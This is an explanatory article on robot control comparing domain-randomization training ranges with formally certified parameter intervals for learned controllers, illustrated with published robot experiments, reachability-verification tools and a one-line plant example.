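# Domain randomization ranges and formally verified parameter intervals for learned controllers

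## What do a training range and a certified interval each claim?

A robot's controller has to work even though nobody knows the robot's masses, frictions and delays exactly. Engineers can address this uncertainty with domain randomization while they train the controller, and with formal verification after training. Both methods use a range of parameter values, such as "actuator gain between 0.5 and 1.5". The two ranges can look identical, but they support different conclusions.

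The *plant* is the physical system under control, such as a walking robot, a drone, or a car's drivetrain, or a mathematical model of that system. The *policy* is the learned controller, a neural network that maps observations to actions such as motor torques. The two form a feedback loop in which each action changes the plant's state and the new state becomes the policy's next input, so a small error can compound. A *plant parameter* is a number in the model, such as a mass, a friction coefficient, a delay, or an actuator gain (how much force one unit of command produces).

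In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward at every step, and an algorithm adjusts the network to increase the sum of rewards, called the *return*. This takes a very large number of trials, so researchers commonly train in simulation and then transfer the trained policy to the machine, as Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain for walking robots in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*.

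A policy often performs worse after transfer from the simulator to the real machine. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between its behavior in the two settings. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call this difference the performance gap and distinguish it from its cause, the mismatch between simulator and world. Some of the mismatch comes from wrong parameter values, because friction and inertia are hard to measure and drift as parts wear. Some comes from effects that the simulator leaves out. Real links bend under load, while simulated ones are perfectly rigid, and a real battery's voltage sags when the motors draw high current, which reduces the torque they can deliver. A range of parameter values addresses wrong values, but it helps with a missing effect only if changing some parameter has a similar result. For example, lowering the actuator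 gain roughly reproduces the effect of a sagging battery, but no change in mass makes a rigid link bend.

Domain randomization means training a policy in a simulator with parameters drawn at random, usually once per *episode* (one simulated trial, from reset to end). Because the simulated system changes from trial to trial, the policy has to find behaviour that works across many parameter values. The technique began with images. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, trace it from a 2017 object detector that Tobin and colleagues trained on randomized textures and lighting to 2018 work by Peng and colleagues, who randomized mass, friction, damping and latency for a robot arm that pushed objects.

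Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every execution its model allows. For a learned controller, the usual theorem is that a given network produces only trajectories that satisfy the requirement when started from any state in a given set. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification techniques it surveys as attempts to prove a statement of that form. It distinguishes verification from *falsification*, the search for a case that makes the policy fail. Falsification can show that a policy violates the requirement, but it can't prove that the policy meets it.

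### The two statements

A recent vibration controller for car powertrains shows the training side in full. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, randomized six physical parameters (two masses, three damping coefficients and the slack in the gears), each within 50% of its nominal value. Their program drew one combination at the start of each episode and held it fixed for 667 steps, or four seconds of simulated driving. Training then pursued this objective:

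*Find the policy with the highest average return, where the average runs over parameters drawn from the chosen distribution.*

A certificate has another shape. In the notation of Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, the parameters *q* lie anywhere in a set *Q* and stay constant, while a disturbance may take a new value in its own bounded set at every step. The *reachable set* at step *k* collects everything the system could be doing at that moment under any of these choices. The system is safe if this set never overlaps the unsafe region up to a fixed final step. With a set of initial states added, the statement is:

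*For every parameter in the set, every initial state in the set and every time up to the horizon, the state stays safe.*

| | Training objective | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | drawn at random from a distribution | every value in a set |
| Initial states | those the simulator resets to | every state in a set |
| Time | rewards added up over an episode | each step up to the horizon |
| Effect of one bad parameter value | lowers the average slightly, or not at all | makes the statement false |
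| Status | an aim that an algorithm pursued | a theorem about a finished policy |

The row on bad values matters most. An average lets good results at some parameter values offset bad results at others, and it weights each value by how often the distribution samples it. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a fundamental mismatch between reinforcement learning and safe control, because a policy can do well on the conditions it meets often and fail badly on rare ones that a better policy would have survived. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, make the same distinction between domain randomization and robust control, which designs for the worst case, and remark that the theoretical guarantees of robust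 control are "largely absent" from domain randomization. Yonezawa and colleagues separately tested their controller at all 256 corners of their ranges, where its mean tracking error was 1.09, against 0.70 for random draws.

The training objective also describes only what the algorithm was meant to achieve, and doesn't guarantee that it succeeded. The certificate doesn't measure how well the controller performs, since a robot that never moves may satisfy every specified safety requirement.

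### Four sets of parameter values

Much confusion goes away once four sets have separate names.

- The *training range* is the set of values from which domain randomization draws, together with the sampling distribution.
- The *certified set* is the set of values for which a verifier has proved the stated property. With a single parameter it is a *certified interval*.
- The *true safe set* is the set of values for which the policy actually has the property in the model, whether or not anyone has proved it.
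- The *deployment set* is the set of values that the real robot can have in use.

The only containment that logic guarantees among them is that the certified set lies inside the true safe set, provided the verifier is *sound*, meaning that it never declares a false statement proved. The certified set may be much smaller than the true safe set, because verifiers seldom compute a reachable set exactly. They compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. If the over-approximation misses the unsafe region, the proof succeeds. If it touches the unsafe region, the reachable set may touch it too, or only the surplus may. The verifier presented in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) can therefore return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Parameter values that end in "unknown" stay outside the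 certified set even when the policy handles them safely. The surplus also tends to grow with the horizon because, as *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) points out, slack in the bounds on the network's output feeds back into the loop and compounds.

The training range has no guaranteed relation to the certified set or to the true safe set. An engineer chooses the range before the policy exists, largely by experience and trial, but the true safe set depends on the finished policy. The training range may extend beyond the true safe set, lie well inside it, or extend beyond it at one end and stop well short of its limit at the other.

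Safety on the robot requires the deployment set to lie inside the true safe set. The true safe set can't be observed directly, so the practical approach is to show that the deployment set lies inside the certified set, which is itself contained in the true safe set. This argument does not use the training range.

The argument also assumes that the model describes the robot. The four sets contain parameter values of a model, and if the real machine does something that the model cannot do at any parameter value, a correct proof about the model may not apply to the machine. In control theory, a model is *reachset-conformant* to a system if, at every time step and for every admissible start and input, the model's reachable set contains everything the system can do. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this condition is both necessary and sufficient for transferring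 safety properties from the model to the system, but for real hardware it can be checked only on a finite number of measurements and never proved in general.

Researchers therefore fit the uncertainty to data. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) enlarged a simple model of two robots until its reachable outputs enclosed every recorded measurement. Lützow and colleagues attach a statistical guarantee to such an enclosure and test their approach on a car's brake system. A certificate is a theorem about the model, so the evidence that it applies to the robot is empirical.

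### A plant in one line

A plant with one state and one unknown parameter is enough to show how the sets come apart:

next *x* = 1.2*x* + *b*·*u*, with the policy *u* = −1.5*x*.

Here *x* is a deviation from where the machine should be, say the lean of something that balances, *u* is the action, and *b* is the actuator gain, which the designer does not know. Left alone (*u* = 0), the deviation grows by 20% a step. The policy is as small as a policy can be, a network with a single weight that pushes against the deviation. Substituting it into the plant gives

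next *x* = (1.2 − 1.5*b*)*x*,

so each step multiplies the deviation by the same number, 1.2 − 1.5*b*. The deviation dies away from every starting point exactly when that number lies strictly between −1 and 1. This means that 1.5*b* must lie between 0.2 and 2.2, and hence that *b* must lie between 0.133 and 1.467. Below the interval the actuator is too weak to overcome the plant's own growth. Above it the policy overcorrects: the machine swings past its target to the other side, a little further each time. At *b* = 0.8 the multiplier is zero and a single step removes the whole deviation.

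If the required property is stability, the true safe set is this interval, without its endpoints. Suppose the designer believes *b* is about 1 and trains on the nominal value plus or minus 50%, as Yonezawa and colleagues do, drawing uniformly from [0.5, 1.5]. Gains from 1.467 to 1.5 are in the training range but outside the true safe set. They make up 3.3% of the range, so about one training episode in thirty runs on a plant that this policy cannot stabilize. At the other end, the policy can stabilize plants with gains below 0.5, down to 0.133, even though training never includes them.

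A policy can fail on a robot even when the training range covers that robot's true dynamics. In this example, a robot with *b* = 1.48 lies within the range, yet the loop is unstable. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) states that if the randomization covers the true dynamics of the target, "the policy will be able to perform in the target domain". This is often true, but not always. Had training settled on *u* = −1.4*x*, the stable interval would have run from 0.143 to 1.571 and covered the whole training range. So and colleagues call a parameter value *feasible* if some policy can keep the system safe there, and every value in [0.5, 1.5] is feasible. The instability is therefore due to this particular policy, whose true safe set is smaller than what was achievable.

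Training may not expose such a fault, because the deviation grows slowly. Even at *b* = 1.5, the worst value in the range, the multiplier is −1.05, so the deviation grows by only 5% a step, or by a factor of 2.65 over 20 steps. A 20-step episode that starts with a deviation of 0.1 ends with one of 0.27. If the reward penalizes only a fall, say at a deviation of 1, the episode counts as a success. After 100 steps, the same deviation would reach about 13.

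The failing strip is therefore hard to see in the average largely because the episode is short. Nguyen-Le and Matni study linear plants of this kind with an infinite-horizon cost, which becomes infinite at the boundary between stable and unstable controllers. Under that cost, a failing strip of any width makes the average infinite. In a 20-step episode, the same strip causes only a modest loss on one draw in thirty.

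A finite horizon has a similar effect on certificates. For example, the requirement might be that a deviation which starts no larger than 1 stays no larger than 3 for 20 steps. At *b* = 1.5, the top of the training range, the deviation reaches 2.65, so the requirement holds. The true safe set for this property runs from about 0.096 to 1.504. A verifier could therefore correctly certify the entire training range, even though the loop is unstable at *b* = 1.5 and the deviation passes 3 at step 23. Ruling out such instability requires a proof about unlimited time. One standard method, which Li and colleagues also cover, uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For the one-line plant, the size of the deviation is such a quantity exactly when *b* lies between 0.133 and 1.467.

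## How are randomization ranges chosen?

The designer of the one-line plant set the range at 50% either side of the nominal gain. Many published ranges have no better basis, but some engineers measure first. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe the whole procedure in *Sim-to-Real* for the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. They took one apart, weighed its parts, estimated the inertias from shape and mass, and measured the friction in the motors. To find the delay, they sent a motor a brief voltage pulse and timed how long the sensors took to report the movement. The delay was typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer that ran the policy.

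They then picked ten quantities to randomize and set lower and upper bounds for each, which they describe as "actual measurements plus small safety margins". Mass ranged over 80–120% of its measured value. Inertia had a wider range, 50–150%, because they had only estimated it. They included motor strength because motors wear, and battery voltage because it depends on the charge. Contact friction was too hard to identify, so they took a typical range for rubber feet on carpet from the literature. At the start of each episode, they sampled new physical parameters uniformly within the bounds.

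The researchers trained 100 controllers for each variant of their method, then ran the three with the highest simulated return three times each on the robot. With an early motor model in the simulator, the real Minitaur sank to its feet because the model made torque proportional to current, whereas a real motor's torque levels off as current rises. The researchers replaced the motor model. When some trotting policies still failed to transfer, they cut the policy's observations to four numbers.

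Other researchers can copy such ranges without repeating the measurements. *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) reuses the Minitaur ranges unchanged, trains with the crude motor model, and tests in a simulator with the realistic one. The randomized policy tends to sink to the ground there too, so varying the crude model's parameters did not make up for the error in its form.

### Published ranges and the reasons for them

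Five other projects show how much practice varies. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017; conference paper 2018) trained the object-pushing arm mentioned earlier. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) used the Laikago, a larger quadruped. *DextrAH-RGB* (2024) covers grasping with a many-fingered hand. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a narrow and a wide range on a two-legged robot. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026) trained a motorized cart to swing a hinged pole upright.

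| Work | Machine | Mass | Friction | Motor strength or gain | Delay | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | arm pushing a puck | links 0.25–4×; puck 0.1–0.4 kg | puck 0.1–5 | controller gains 0.5–2× | 1–8 ms on average, added to a 40 ms step | none for the widths |
| Tan and colleagues | Minitaur quadruped | 0.8–1.2× | foot contact 0.5–1.25 | 0.8–1.2× | 0–40 ms | measurement plus margins; literature for contact |
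| Xie and colleagues | Laikago quadruped | 0.8–1.2× | not randomized | position gain ±20 Nm/rad | 0–20 ms | none |
| *DextrAH-RGB* | many-fingered hand | object 0.5–3× | object contact 0.3–1.2 | joint stiffness 0.5–2× | – | end points of automatic widening |
| Dai and colleagues, narrow | 19 kg biped | payload −1 to 3 kg | 0.4–1.2 | – | – | none ("nominal") |
| Dai and colleagues, wide | same biped | payload −1 to 20 kg | 0.05–1.5 | – | – | wide enough to include two test conditions |
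| Xu and Tran | cart and pole | fixed | fixed | torque constant ±5% | – | sensitivity analysis, then trial |

(× means a multiple of the nominal value; a dash means no listed range.)

Choosing a training range means choosing a sampling distribution as well as bounds. Peng and colleagues sampled masses, frictions and gains on a logarithmic scale. Link masses ranged from 0.25 to 4 times nominal, so half of them fell below nominal. Uniform sampling over the same interval would have put only a fifth of them there.

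Peng and colleagues also tested which quantities were worth randomizing. Their full policy succeeded in 89% of trials on the real arm. Success fell to 64% when link masses were fixed during training, 48% when puck friction was fixed, and 29% when the time step between actions was fixed. These are strong effects for 17 to 28 trials each. They help show whether to randomize a parameter, but they don't explain why link mass should range up to 4 times its nominal value rather than 2.

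The center of a range can be measured even when its width is a guess. OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), on a robot hand, centers many parameters on values found by calibrating the simulator. Recent papers on robot hands have not converged on widths. For the friction of the hand itself, *DexMimicAnything* (2026) draws from 0.2 to 1.0, while *Aero Hand Open* (2026) uses 0.5 to 1.0 at the fingertips, though the materials may differ. Ranges that appear in code may also not be the ones used in training. The *Aero Hand Open* program drew a random friction and mass for the cube in the hand but overwrote both before updating the simulator, so every policy trained with a cube friction of 0.3 and a mass of 69.2 grams.

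Some ranges also stand in for physics that the simulator lacks. The random time step in the arm experiment was a simple model of controller delay. *Isaac Gym* (2021), a simulator that reproduces OpenAI's hand setup, represents unmodelled dynamics by pushing the object with random forces. Tan and colleagues found that random pushes and random parameters had similar effects on their policies, and note that an error in a physical parameter acts like an extra force on the robot. An engineer therefore has good reason to widen the mass range if doing so makes a policy tolerate forces that the model omits, even if the robot's mass never changes.

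### Letting an algorithm set the range

One family of methods widens the range as the policy improves. He and Xu trace it to automatic domain randomization, which OpenAI used in 2019 for a hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. In *DextrAH-RGB*, every object starts at its nominal mass, and the range grows to between half and three times that value. Xu and Tran instead used a fixed schedule, widening the margins linearly over the first 100 episodes. In both cases, the policy learns an easy version of the task first. The final width depends on what the policy could master and where the designers set the end point, neither of which is a measurement of the robot.

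*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* adds a stopping rule based on recorded data from the target system. It trains several *critics*, networks that estimate future return, to disagree on dynamics not seen in training. It widens the randomization range until their disagreement on the recorded data falls below a threshold. This tests whether the recorded data resemble the training data, which is weaker than testing whether the policy is safe.

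A second approach learns the distribution. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues, 2019) starts with a deliberately wide range that includes both solvable and unsolvable settings. The algorithm raises the probability of parameter values at which the current policy earns a high return. A penalty for moving away from the starting distribution keeps it from settling on a few easy cases. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the range of torso sizes narrowed from between −0.1 and 0.2 to between 0.0015 and 0.09, which excluded the impossible negative sizes. But the learned friction range for the same hopper ran from −3 to 3, which still included physically impossible negative values. The algorithm had no data from a real robot, so it could only find where the simulated task was solvable.

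The third approach fits the distribution to real data. He and Xu describe two versions that repeatedly collect data from the robot. SimOpt adjusts the distribution until simulated trajectories match real ones, and BayRn searches for the distribution whose policies achieve the highest return on the real robot. *Offline domain randomization* instead fits the distribution to a fixed log of transitions (state, action, next state) from the real system before any policy training.

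Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyze this method for a normal distribution over the parameters, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The fit chooses the μ and Σ that maximize

*the sum, over all logged transitions, of the logarithm of the transition's average probability when parameters come from that distribution.*

Their first theorem states that, as the log grows, the fitted pair (μ, Σ) converges in probability to (*ξ*\*, 0), where *ξ*\* is the true parameter vector. The setting assumes that the real system is one member of the simulator family and that the logged transitions are independent draws. Four further assumptions do the work:

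- The simulator's transition probabilities are bounded and vary continuously with the parameters.
- The search covers a closed and bounded region.
- Every logged transition has at least some fixed positive probability under every candidate distribution.
- Only the distribution concentrated at *ξ*\* reproduces the true transitions on the states and actions in the log (*identifiability*).

A second theorem strengthens the result to almost-sure convergence if the log-probability of a transition also changes at a bounded rate as μ and Σ change. The third assumption is restrictive because even ordinary Gaussian noise violates it, but Fickinger and colleagues prove that a milder condition on rare transitions is enough for the first theorem.

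The limit has zero width, as the one-line plant illustrates. Suppose the next state includes sensor noise of known variance σ², and the fitted distribution over the gain *b* has variance *s*². The simulator then predicts a variance of σ² + *s*²*u*² for the next state. The real plant has one gain, so the variance in the log is only σ², and the best fit is *s* = 0. If the log contains only moments when the action *u* was zero, however, the gain drops out of the equation, every distribution over *b* fits equally well, and identifiability fails. For such cases, a third theorem shows convergence to the set of distributions that are indistinguishable given the data, although Fickinger and colleagues can give no general bound on that set's size.

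Even a perfect fit therefore estimates only one system at one time, not a fleet of robots or one robot as its joints wear. If no simulator setting matches the real system, the fit converges to the setting that best explains the data, which may be a poor one to train on. For example, Dai and colleagues used a second simulator in place of the real world and fitted a single friction coefficient to recorded motion. They got 0.89, but the true setting was 0.25. The policy trained at the fitted value failed in every test segment.

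### What excessive width costs

Wider randomization ranges can make a controller more robust but lower its average performance, so the ranges should not be made as wide as possible. In simulation, Tan and colleagues found that controllers trained with randomization varied less across test conditions but had a lower average return. Randomization still helped on the real Minitaur robot.

Xie and colleagues concluded from experiments on the Laikago robot that randomization can be "neither necessary nor sufficient". Their policies trained without randomization trotted and paced on the real robot at the first attempt. In simulation, the trotting policies tolerated about 9 kg of added mass and 17 ms of delay, and on the real robot they tolerated 10 kg and 16 ms. The simulator's actual errors were far smaller, typically under 5% for the body mass and under 4 ms for delay, so randomization had little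 to correct. To show that randomization was not sufficient, they made the control design worse by withholding the body's velocity from the policy or making the joints stiff. These policies failed on the robot with or without randomization.

Randomization also increased robustness to one parameter while reducing it for another. For pacing policies without velocity feedback, it raised the tolerated delay from 12 to 38 ms but cut the mass they could carry from 18 to 9 kg, even though mass was also randomized. With the standard design, it cut the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 meters per second. When Xie and colleagues randomized only delay, up to 20 ms, the tolerated delay rose from 17 to 32 ms, well beyond the training range. They recommend randomizing only the parameters that matter. They tested one robot at moderate gaits, with three policies per setting in simulation, and expect that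 faster motions may need more randomization.

The cart-pole results also suggest that randomizing less can work better. Only one of the swing-up controllers that Xu and Tran tried in the laboratory worked, and it was trained with three motor constants randomized by ±5%. Controllers trained with four or all parameters randomized by ±10% failed, as did those trained without randomization. One four-parameter run, which used the full ±10% from the first episode, never learned the task even in simulation. The successful run also had a different training schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of range width, and Xu and Tran call it limited evidence. To stay close to a model they trusted, they chose parameters with low to moderate influence on the motion. Xie and colleagues give the conflicting advice to look for parameters with high influence. Neither group tested the other's recommendation.

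A range can also contain infeasible values, which no policy could handle. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, call a value feasible if some policy can achieve a chosen minimum return. In one of their test cases, an agent on a small platform surrounded by lava searches for a goal it can't see. It loses 1 point for each step without reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. Stepping into the lava loses 15 points and ends the episode. Uniform randomization puts most goals in the lava, which makes the task infeasible, so the agent learns to jump in at once rather than lose 20 points in a failed search. This policy has the best average return, but it fails for every goal that the agent could have reached.

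Training against the worst case in the range does not help here, because the worst cases are the impossible ones. Lanier and colleagues instead use an adversary that picks hard parameter values but receives a large penalty for infeasible ones. In the lava world and three simulated locomotion tasks, their agents did better in the worst feasible case than agents trained by domain randomization. The method needs an estimate of feasibility, which they get by training a separate policy for each candidate value. This takes a lot of computation, and a failed training run does not prove that no policy could succeed.

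A range can be too wide for a policy even when every value in it is feasible. In the one-line plant, a policy *u* = −*kx* stabilizes the gain *b* when *kb* lies between 0.2 and 2.2. A single weight *k* can therefore cover a range of gains only if the largest is less than 11 times the smallest. For gains from 0.1 to 1.5 the ratio is 15, so no single *k* works for the whole range, although each gain on its own is easy to control. A policy with memory can overcome this limit because it can infer the gain from how the plant responds. In Peng and colleagues' arm experiment, a network with memory succeeded in 89% of real trials, compared with 67% for one that saw only the current state.

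### Robots that leave the range

Dai and colleagues compared a range that was too narrow with one that was too wide in a single experiment. They tested a biped that weighs about 19 kg and stands on point feet, once with a 15 kg payload and once on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. Both conditions lie outside the narrow range in the table and inside the wide one. In simulation, the narrow-range policy completed 3% of the test segments with the payload and 54% on the slippery floor. The wide-range policy completed none in either condition. It had learned to walk on its knees, which keeps the robot stable across the whole range, but Dai and colleagues counted this as failure because the task was upright walking. If the task had only required the robot not to fall over, the wide-range policy might have been judged the successful one.

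Dai and colleagues' own method adapts the policy to a new condition instead of trying to cover every condition in advance. They run 20 different policies on the robot under the new condition, collect about 30 minutes of motion, and use it to adapt a learned model of the dynamics. They then continue training the narrow-range policy inside that model. On the real robot, with five trials per condition, the original policy failed all its trials, while the adapted ones succeeded in 80% with the payload and in all trials on an oiled surface. The method requires running the robot in the dangerous condition first, and they name safer data collection as future work.

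The training range is usually a tuning choice, adjusted until the policy trains and transfers, and it need not be an estimate of the deployment set. An engineer who wants a certificate therefore can't simply copy it into the verifier. The Minitaur's delay range extends to 40 ms, about twice the measured value. The pushing arm's range includes quadrupled link masses, which the arm will never have, and the biped's narrow range left out a load that the robot later had to carry. The deployment set needs its own evidence, such as measurements, wear limits, and the loads and floors that the operator will allow.

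## How does a reachability tool certify an interval of masses, frictions or delays?

After choosing a deployment set, an engineer can use a *reachability tool* to try to prove that the policy keeps the robot safe at every value in the set. The tool over-approximates the reachable set one *control period* at a time. A control period is the time between two successive actions of the policy.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical problem from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition among verification tools. A motor at the pivot of a pendulum has to swing it toward upright. The pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from vertical, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2 radians per second. A network with two hidden layers of 25 neurons sets the torque every 0.05 seconds. From 0.5 seconds to 1 second after the start, the angle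 must stay between 0 and 1 radian, so the analysis has to cover 20 control periods.

The tool begins with the set of all allowed initial states and repeats three steps:

1. It encloses the network's output over the current set of states.
2. It propagates the plant's equations over one control period, for every state in the set, every action in the enclosure and every parameter value in the interval. The action stays constant during the period but the state keeps moving, so the tool bounds the state between samples as well.
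3. It compares the result with the unsafe set. If the two do not overlap, the set at the end of the period becomes the starting set for the next one.

For the first step, many tools bound each neuron's output with straight lines. A common neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input *z* if *z* is positive and zero otherwise. If *z* can be anything from −1 to 1, the output lies between 0 and the line (*z* + 1)/2. This upper line is exact at both ends of the interval, but at *z* = 0 it gives 0.5 where the neuron gives 0. Such gaps are one source of the surplus in an over-approximation. Combining the lines layer by layer gives two linear functions of the state, one below the network's output and one above it.

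If the tool reaches the horizon without an overlap, the proof is complete. If it finds an overlap, it returns the "unknown" verdict from the first section. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls this verdict "inconclusive".

For example, the competition's quadrotor drone has 12 state variables, six of which start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. The tool JuliaReach could not verify the controller over this set, and succeeded only when each of the six ranges was a hundred times narrower. Another tool, CORA, verified the same controller over the full set in 30 seconds, so the controller was safe and JuliaReach's result was inconclusive because its calculation was too imprecise.

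### How each parameter enters

Reachability tools accept a set of initial states, so users usually supply an interval of parameter values by turning the parameter into a state.

**Mass.** The pendulum's angular acceleration is

(*g*/*L*) sin *θ* + (*T* − *cω*)/(*mL*²),

where *θ* is the angle, *ω* the angular velocity, *T* the torque, *m* the mass, *L* the length, *c* a friction coefficient and *g* gravity. The competition sets both *m* and *L* to 0.5, so the equation multiplies the torque by 8. To cover every mass from 0.4 to 0.6, an engineer adds *m* as a third state variable with derivative zero and initial set [0.4, 0.6]. The multiplier can then be anything from 6.7 to 10, but it stays constant during each run. The network does not receive *m* as an input, so the proof concerns one policy for all these masses.

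The same encoding works for an actuator gain or for the coefficient *c* of friction proportional to speed. The encoding makes the problem harder even when the interval is narrow. The torque enters the equation linearly when the mass is fixed, but once the mass is a state, the tool must bound a product of two uncertain quantities.

Dry friction, such as that between a rubber foot and a floor, does not vary smoothly with speed. In the simplest model, while the surfaces slide, friction opposes the motion and equals the friction coefficient times the force pressing them together. While they stick, friction takes whatever value prevents motion, up to the same limit. The model therefore needs separate equations for sliding forward, sliding backward and sticking, with rules for switching between them.

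An unknown friction coefficient makes it uncertain when an object switches between sticking and sliding. Suppose a force of 5 newtons pushes sideways on a 1 kg block. Gravity presses the block down with 9.81 newtons, so it sticks if the coefficient is at least 0.51 and slides otherwise. For an interval of 0.4 to 0.6, the tool has to follow both cases, and each later switch can divide the set of possible states again. Merging the pieces keeps their number down but adds states the block can't reach. The engineer could instead replace friction with an arbitrary force within the friction limits. This is sound, but it includes forces that push the block in the direction it is sliding, which friction with a stationary floor never does. None of the 12 ARCH-COMP benchmarks includes dry friction.

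**Delay.** If an action takes *d* control periods to reach the plant, the model has to remember the last *d* actions. Each becomes a stored state, and at every step the stored values move one place along the queue. With a delay of one step, the one-line plant becomes

next *x* = 1.2*x* + *b*·(stored *u*), next stored *u* = −1.5*x*.

The number of states depends on *d*, so the tool checks each delay as a separate case. Without a delay, the policy stabilizes the system for every gain *b* from 0.133 to 1.467. With one step of delay, the deviation oscillates once *b* exceeds 0.24. The size of the swings changes by a factor of √(1.5*b*) per step, so they grow when *b* is above 0.667, and the policy fails even at the nominal gain of 1. Two steps of delay lower the upper limit to 0.377. A delay that is not a whole number of periods needs one more parameter, the moment within the period at which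 the new action takes over.

For some systems, a single certificate can cover all delays. Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, prove this for positive systems, whose state variables never become negative if they start at zero or above. They bound the network between two linear functions and then test one matrix for each bound. Their example has three state variables, and each of the 18 entries in its two plant matrices can vary within an interval 0.5 wide. They also tried a more general method that stores delayed states and inputs in a queue, but it failed to certify one of two test configurations and took tens of thousands of times longer than the matrix tests on the other. Most robots are not positive systems, however, because their joint velocities and position errors can be positive or negative.

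### When a variable appears twice

The main technical obstacle is already visible in the one-line plant. Let *b* lie in [0.5, 1.4] and *x* in [−1, 1]. A crude tool evaluates next *x* = 1.2*x* + *b*·*u* piece by piece:

- The term 1.2*x* lies in [−1.2, 1.2].
- The action *u* = −1.5*x* lies in [−1.5, 1.5], so *b*·*u* lies in [−2.1, 2.1].
- The sum lies in [−3.3, 3.3].

The bound of 3.3 would require *x* to be 1 in the first term and −1 in the second. If the tool substitutes the policy first, it gets (1.2 − 1.5*b*)*x*. The factor in parentheses lies between −0.9 and 0.45, so the next deviation is at most 0.9.

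The gap between the two bounds grows with each step. Over the first three steps, the crude bounds are 3.3, 10.9 and 35.9, while the better ones are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. The earlier requirement was that the deviation stay within 3, so the crude calculation is inconclusive after one step, even though the true deviation never exceeds its starting limit of 1.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, call this the *dependency problem*: bounding methods treat each occurrence of a variable as if it were independent of the others. Rewriting the formula sometimes reduces the problem. They wanted to prove that neighboring trajectories of a controlled system converge, which requires a certain quantity never to be positive. In a one-dimensional example, the standard formula bounds this quantity between −5.75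 and 1.5. An algebraically identical formula that multiplies out fewer terms bounds it between −5 and 0, and only this second range rules out positive values.

Tools also lose the relations between variables when they pass only intervals from the network to the plant, or from one step to the next. CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, propagates sets in two ways. *Concrete* propagation replaces the reachable set with a box after every step, which discards any relation between the state variables or between their values at different times. *Symbolic* propagation expresses the bounds on later states as linear functions of the initial state and the disturbances. It keeps more of these relations but takes more computation, so CLIPPER uses it only where the concrete calculation fails.

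Other tools keep the links with polynomials. In the one-line plant, write the gain as *b* = 0.95 + 0.45*β*, where *β* can be anything from −1 to 1. After one step the deviation is

−0.225*x* − 0.675*βx*.

The two terms can contribute at most 0.225 and 0.675, which add up to 0.9, so even a term-by-term bound is now exact. After two steps the deviation is approximately

0.051*x* + 0.304*βx* + 0.456*β*²*x*,

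with a bound of 0.81. Because *β* stays in the formula, the second step uses the same gain as the first, as it should for a constant parameter.

The number of terms grows with each step. A *Taylor model* keeps the terms up to a chosen degree and adds an interval that contains the rest. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach use Taylor models for the plant. CORA uses *polynomial zonotopes*, the sets of values that such a polynomial takes as symbols like *β* range from −1 to 1. Both representations can describe curved sets, but they require more computation than boxes.

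The remaining remedy is to split the set and bound each piece separately. Splitting the range of *x* at zero lowers the crude one-step bound from 3.3 to 2.1, and splitting each half again lowers it to 1.5. Finer pieces bring the bound as close to 0.9 as desired. Splitting the range of *b* would not help here, because the piece that contains 1.4 still gives 3.3.

Splitting the parameter interval also helps because part of an interval may pass when the whole fails. Suppose the engineer wants to prove that every step shrinks the deviation for all gains in [0.5, 1.5], and cuts the interval into ten equal pieces. With the better formula, the first nine pieces pass. The last one fails because it contains unstable gains, so the certified interval is [0.5, 1.4]. The gains from 1.4 to 1.467 are safe but stay uncertified until the engineer cuts the last piece further.

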